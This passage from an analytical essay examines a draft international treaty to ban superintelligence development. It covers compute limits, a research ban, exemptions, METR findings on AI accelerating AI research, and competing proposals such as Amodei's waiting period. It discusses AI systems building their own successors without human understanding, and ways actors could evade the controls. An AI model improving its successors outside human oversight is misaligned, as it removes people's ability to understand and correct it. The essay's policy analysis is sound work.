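- **Better chip designs.** The chip limit counts computing capacity, so improved chips wouldn't entitle anyone to more of it. But they would use less electricity, which would make an illegal data centre easier to hide.

A division of the authority would classify each piece of research as controlled or banned. Scientists could continue controlled research if they let the authority review it. Nobody could fund, teach, publish or carry out banned research.

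If algorithms kept improving, the authority would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. It could avoid this by widening the ban to cover research on algorithms and monitoring researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Officials might interview some of them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. This would affect far fewer people than monitoring home computers, but it would affect them much more severely, since some would have to give up their profession. As a precedent for helping them, Scher and colleagues point to an international centre that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work in the 1990s.

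The research ban would have to work very well to preserve the chip limit for decades. If it slowed progress from threefold a year to 1.5-fold, the hundredfold gap between two years and a week would close in about 11 years instead of four. Progress would have to stay below about 17% a year for the gap to last 30 years. Large secret projects might be easy enough to notice, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware could work on other approaches to AI. The authority would try to measure such progress by testing models that developers train with permission, using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

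If the ban worked like the wartime secrecy orders on American patents, it would slow progress but might also drive firms away from legal work in related areas.

Scher and colleagues hope the research ban would do negligible damage outside AI. This is plausible for training algorithms, which have few other uses, but less so for chips. They note that inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a smartphone chip, even when both are made with some of the same processes. That would help inspectors monitor production, but it wouldn't separate AI chip research from other chip research, because a better manufacturing process can improve both kinds of chip. If the authority banned research on these shared processes, phones and scientific computers might improve more slowly too.

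The list of restricted research could also grow. Scher and colleagues say it might come to include consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently, or other approaches to AI such as brain-inspired systems and connectomics, the mapping of connections between brain cells. Connectomics is also a branch of neuroscience, so if the authority restricted it because it might lead to superintelligence, the ban would extend well beyond AI companies.

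### Exemptions, and who can change the rules

The draft leaves a lot of AI legal. People could keep using existing chatbots, and factories could keep making current AI chips under supervision. Researchers could develop AI for particular purposes, such as diagnosing diseases, discovering drugs, modelling the climate or controlling a robot that does one job. The authority could allow training above 10^24 FLOP for uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars.

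These exemptions matter in biology, for example. The genome model Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each letter, so Evo 2 would have taken about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than twice the limit, though Evo 2 can't hold a conversation or plan a project. Its developers would have needed an exemption, and the authority would have had to decide whether a model of all known life was specific enough to qualify.

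The rules for changing the limits are looser than those for changing the treaty's basic aims. A technical body would propose changes to the FLOP limits, the chip limit and the list of restricted research. Its director could make urgent changes immediately, but they would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved them. The council's only members at first would be the United States and China, and either could veto a change. The two countries could also amend the treaty itself without the consent of other members, who would be invited to a review conference every three years.

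The 30-day expiry would prevent a frightened official from tightening the rules permanently. But once both powers had accepted a restriction, either could block its removal. Scher and colleagues consider this an advantage because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It also means a restriction could outlast the reason for it. Researchers could ask the authority to clarify or move a boundary, but only governments could use the procedure for settling disputes. A French laboratory that lost a promising line of work would depend on its government to complain, and France would have no vote on the council.

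The treaty would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could lift the restrictions once scientists had consistently solved problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, for several years. They would also want agreement that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions seem sensible, but people could argue for decades about whether they had been met.

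### When existing models can help build better ones

The draft lets people run existing models with little supervision because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wrote that if a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require "more invasive measures".

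Recent evidence makes it doubtful that this condition still holds. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

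The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

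Other assessments support this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met this threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

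If governments adopted the MIRI draft now, they would have to decide what to do about models that can help with AI research. They could withdraw the most capable ones, but people would lose tools they already use. Or they could allow the models and check what people ask them to do. Companies already look for users trying to make biological weapons, so some of the methods exist. But work on a better training algorithm can look much like ordinary programming, so the authority might have to read a lot of innocent requests.

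Inspectors could visit the data centres that run the most capable models from companies such as Anthropic. A model that anyone can download is harder to control, because a group could run it on 16 H100s at an unmonitored site. METR's estimate probably overstates what such a group could do, since Anthropic also has expert staff and enormous computing resources. Even so, the ban would have to cover some uses of existing models, which its drafters had hoped to exempt.

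Waiting has also weakened the numerical limits. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 4.3 in the sixteen months between August 2025 and December 2026. To get the protection that a limit of 10^24 FLOP offered in 2025, negotiators would now have to start at about 2.3 × 10^23, which 16 H100s could reach in less than six months. If AI assistance has also doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, to ninefold a year, the gap between two years and a week would close in 2.1 years instead of 4.2. METR didn't measure that ninefold rate, so the 2.1-year figure is only an illustration.

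### Narrower and looser proposals

Other proposals would leave more AI development alone. Aguirre's 2025 book-length essay, *Keep the Future Human*, expanded his earlier plan to limit computation. The Future of Life Institute, which he cofounded, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a law that would slow leading AI companies without stopping them.

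| Proposal | What it would forbid | What would stay permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | New training above 10^24 FLOP, and research that makes general AI much stronger or cheaper | Existing models, small training runs and AI for particular uses |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above about 10^27 FLOP, and running a system at more than about 10^20 FLOP per second | General models below those limits, specialized tools and research on algorithms |
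| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence, until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support | All AI short of superintelligence |
| Amodei | Using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for its first 60 to 90 days, and any training or use that the government blocks as too risky | Other AI development, including larger training runs and better chips |

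Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A self-driving car is autonomous but can't do much except drive, so he would regulate it more lightly than a system with all three properties, whose developers would face strict legal liability for harm. He would limit the computing power used to run a system to the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, which would affect only the largest data centres.

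His training limit is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and 16 H100s would need about 2,000 years to reach it. But he doesn't propose a ban on research, so developers could train more capable models under the same limit each year. At the threefold rate, after about 6.3 years they could achieve with 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^27 today. The authority would have to lower the limit every year to hold capabilities steady. His limit would start much further from ordinary computers than MIRI's, but it would allow more dangerous models in the meantime.

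The Statement on Superintelligence is narrower than either plan because it specifies only what to avoid. It leaves open how close developers may come to superintelligence, how to measure this, and whether to restrict research. Its signers could agree on the ban and still disagree about nearly everything in the MIRI draft. A government that adopted the Statement as law would need some safety margin, and a wider margin would affect more of other AI.

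Amodei's waiting period is designed to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposed wording, which would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially. The rule applies to new models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would not cover someone who cheaply reproduced last year's model. Cheaper training therefore wouldn't force the agency to watch home computers. This makes the rule easier to keep narrow, but it also means the rule delays superintelligence rather than preventing it.

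The delay would probably be short. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of wide ranges. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. If dangerous AI were six generations of models away, as he optimistically supposes, six 14-day waits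 would add only 12 weeks.

Lifland supports the waiting period but would rather pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown, and he names the MIRI draft as one acceptable form of agreement. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, a law that binds only American companies can't provide enough time.

### What people would lose

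Amodei opposes a pause partly because of the benefits people would lose. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Even a temporary ban would delay cures until it was too late for many people in his father's position.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. But they argue that people could keep current AI and develop specialized systems, and that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI that outperforms humans at every task.

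Specialized systems would replace only some of the lost benefits. A model that predicts protein structures can help chemists find a drug without being able to do anything else. But if cures depend on AI that can read across all of medicine, form hypotheses and plan experiments, the treaty would probably forbid the most useful systems, because the same abilities would help them do AI research.

How long a delay the treaty could justify depends heavily on the probability of disaster. Suppose the forbidden AI would otherwise prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world total. If the treaty removed a 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people, it would save 800 million lives on average, as many as would be lost through 40 years of delay. If it removed only a 1% chance, four years of delay would cancel the gain. This rough calculation leaves out future generations, and counting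 them would strengthen the case for the treaty if extinction is the main danger.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, while Scher and colleagues think companies are not on course to solve alignment in time. That disagreement matters more here than any difference over the value of medicine. The treaty would also have to reduce the risk, not just postpone it, so its benefits would depend on whether researchers used the extra time well.

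### Whether the ban would encourage authoritarian government

Critics also fear that a ban would give governments too much power. Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse the systems their proposed treaty requires, including centralized AI hardware, monitored training and files on researchers. The treaty would let members use cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes against a project to build superintelligence, even in a country that had left. A country that wanted to leave would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable.

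They reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They propose to limit abuse through international oversight, narrow legal powers and transparency. The risk of such concentrated power is a good reason to worry about a race, but it doesn't show that the treaty would be safe. Two governments would hold nearly all the power to change the treaty, and they might share an interest in monitoring researchers or keeping other countries behind.

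Amodei has a different worry, that a pause would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. This is a strong objection to an American pause without China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of such a pause. The objection is weaker against a treaty that binds both countries and lets each inspect the other's data centres. But the United States would give up its lead and would have to trust inspections to find any secret Chinese project.

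The draft partly answers Thiel's objection that a state able to stop dangerous AI would have to monitor every keystroke. Its drafters chose the 16-chip limit so that most households would be unaffected, and proposed the research ban so that the limit could stay at 16. If secret research advanced anyway, the treaty's members would have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and a growing risk of someone evading the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might eventually have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.
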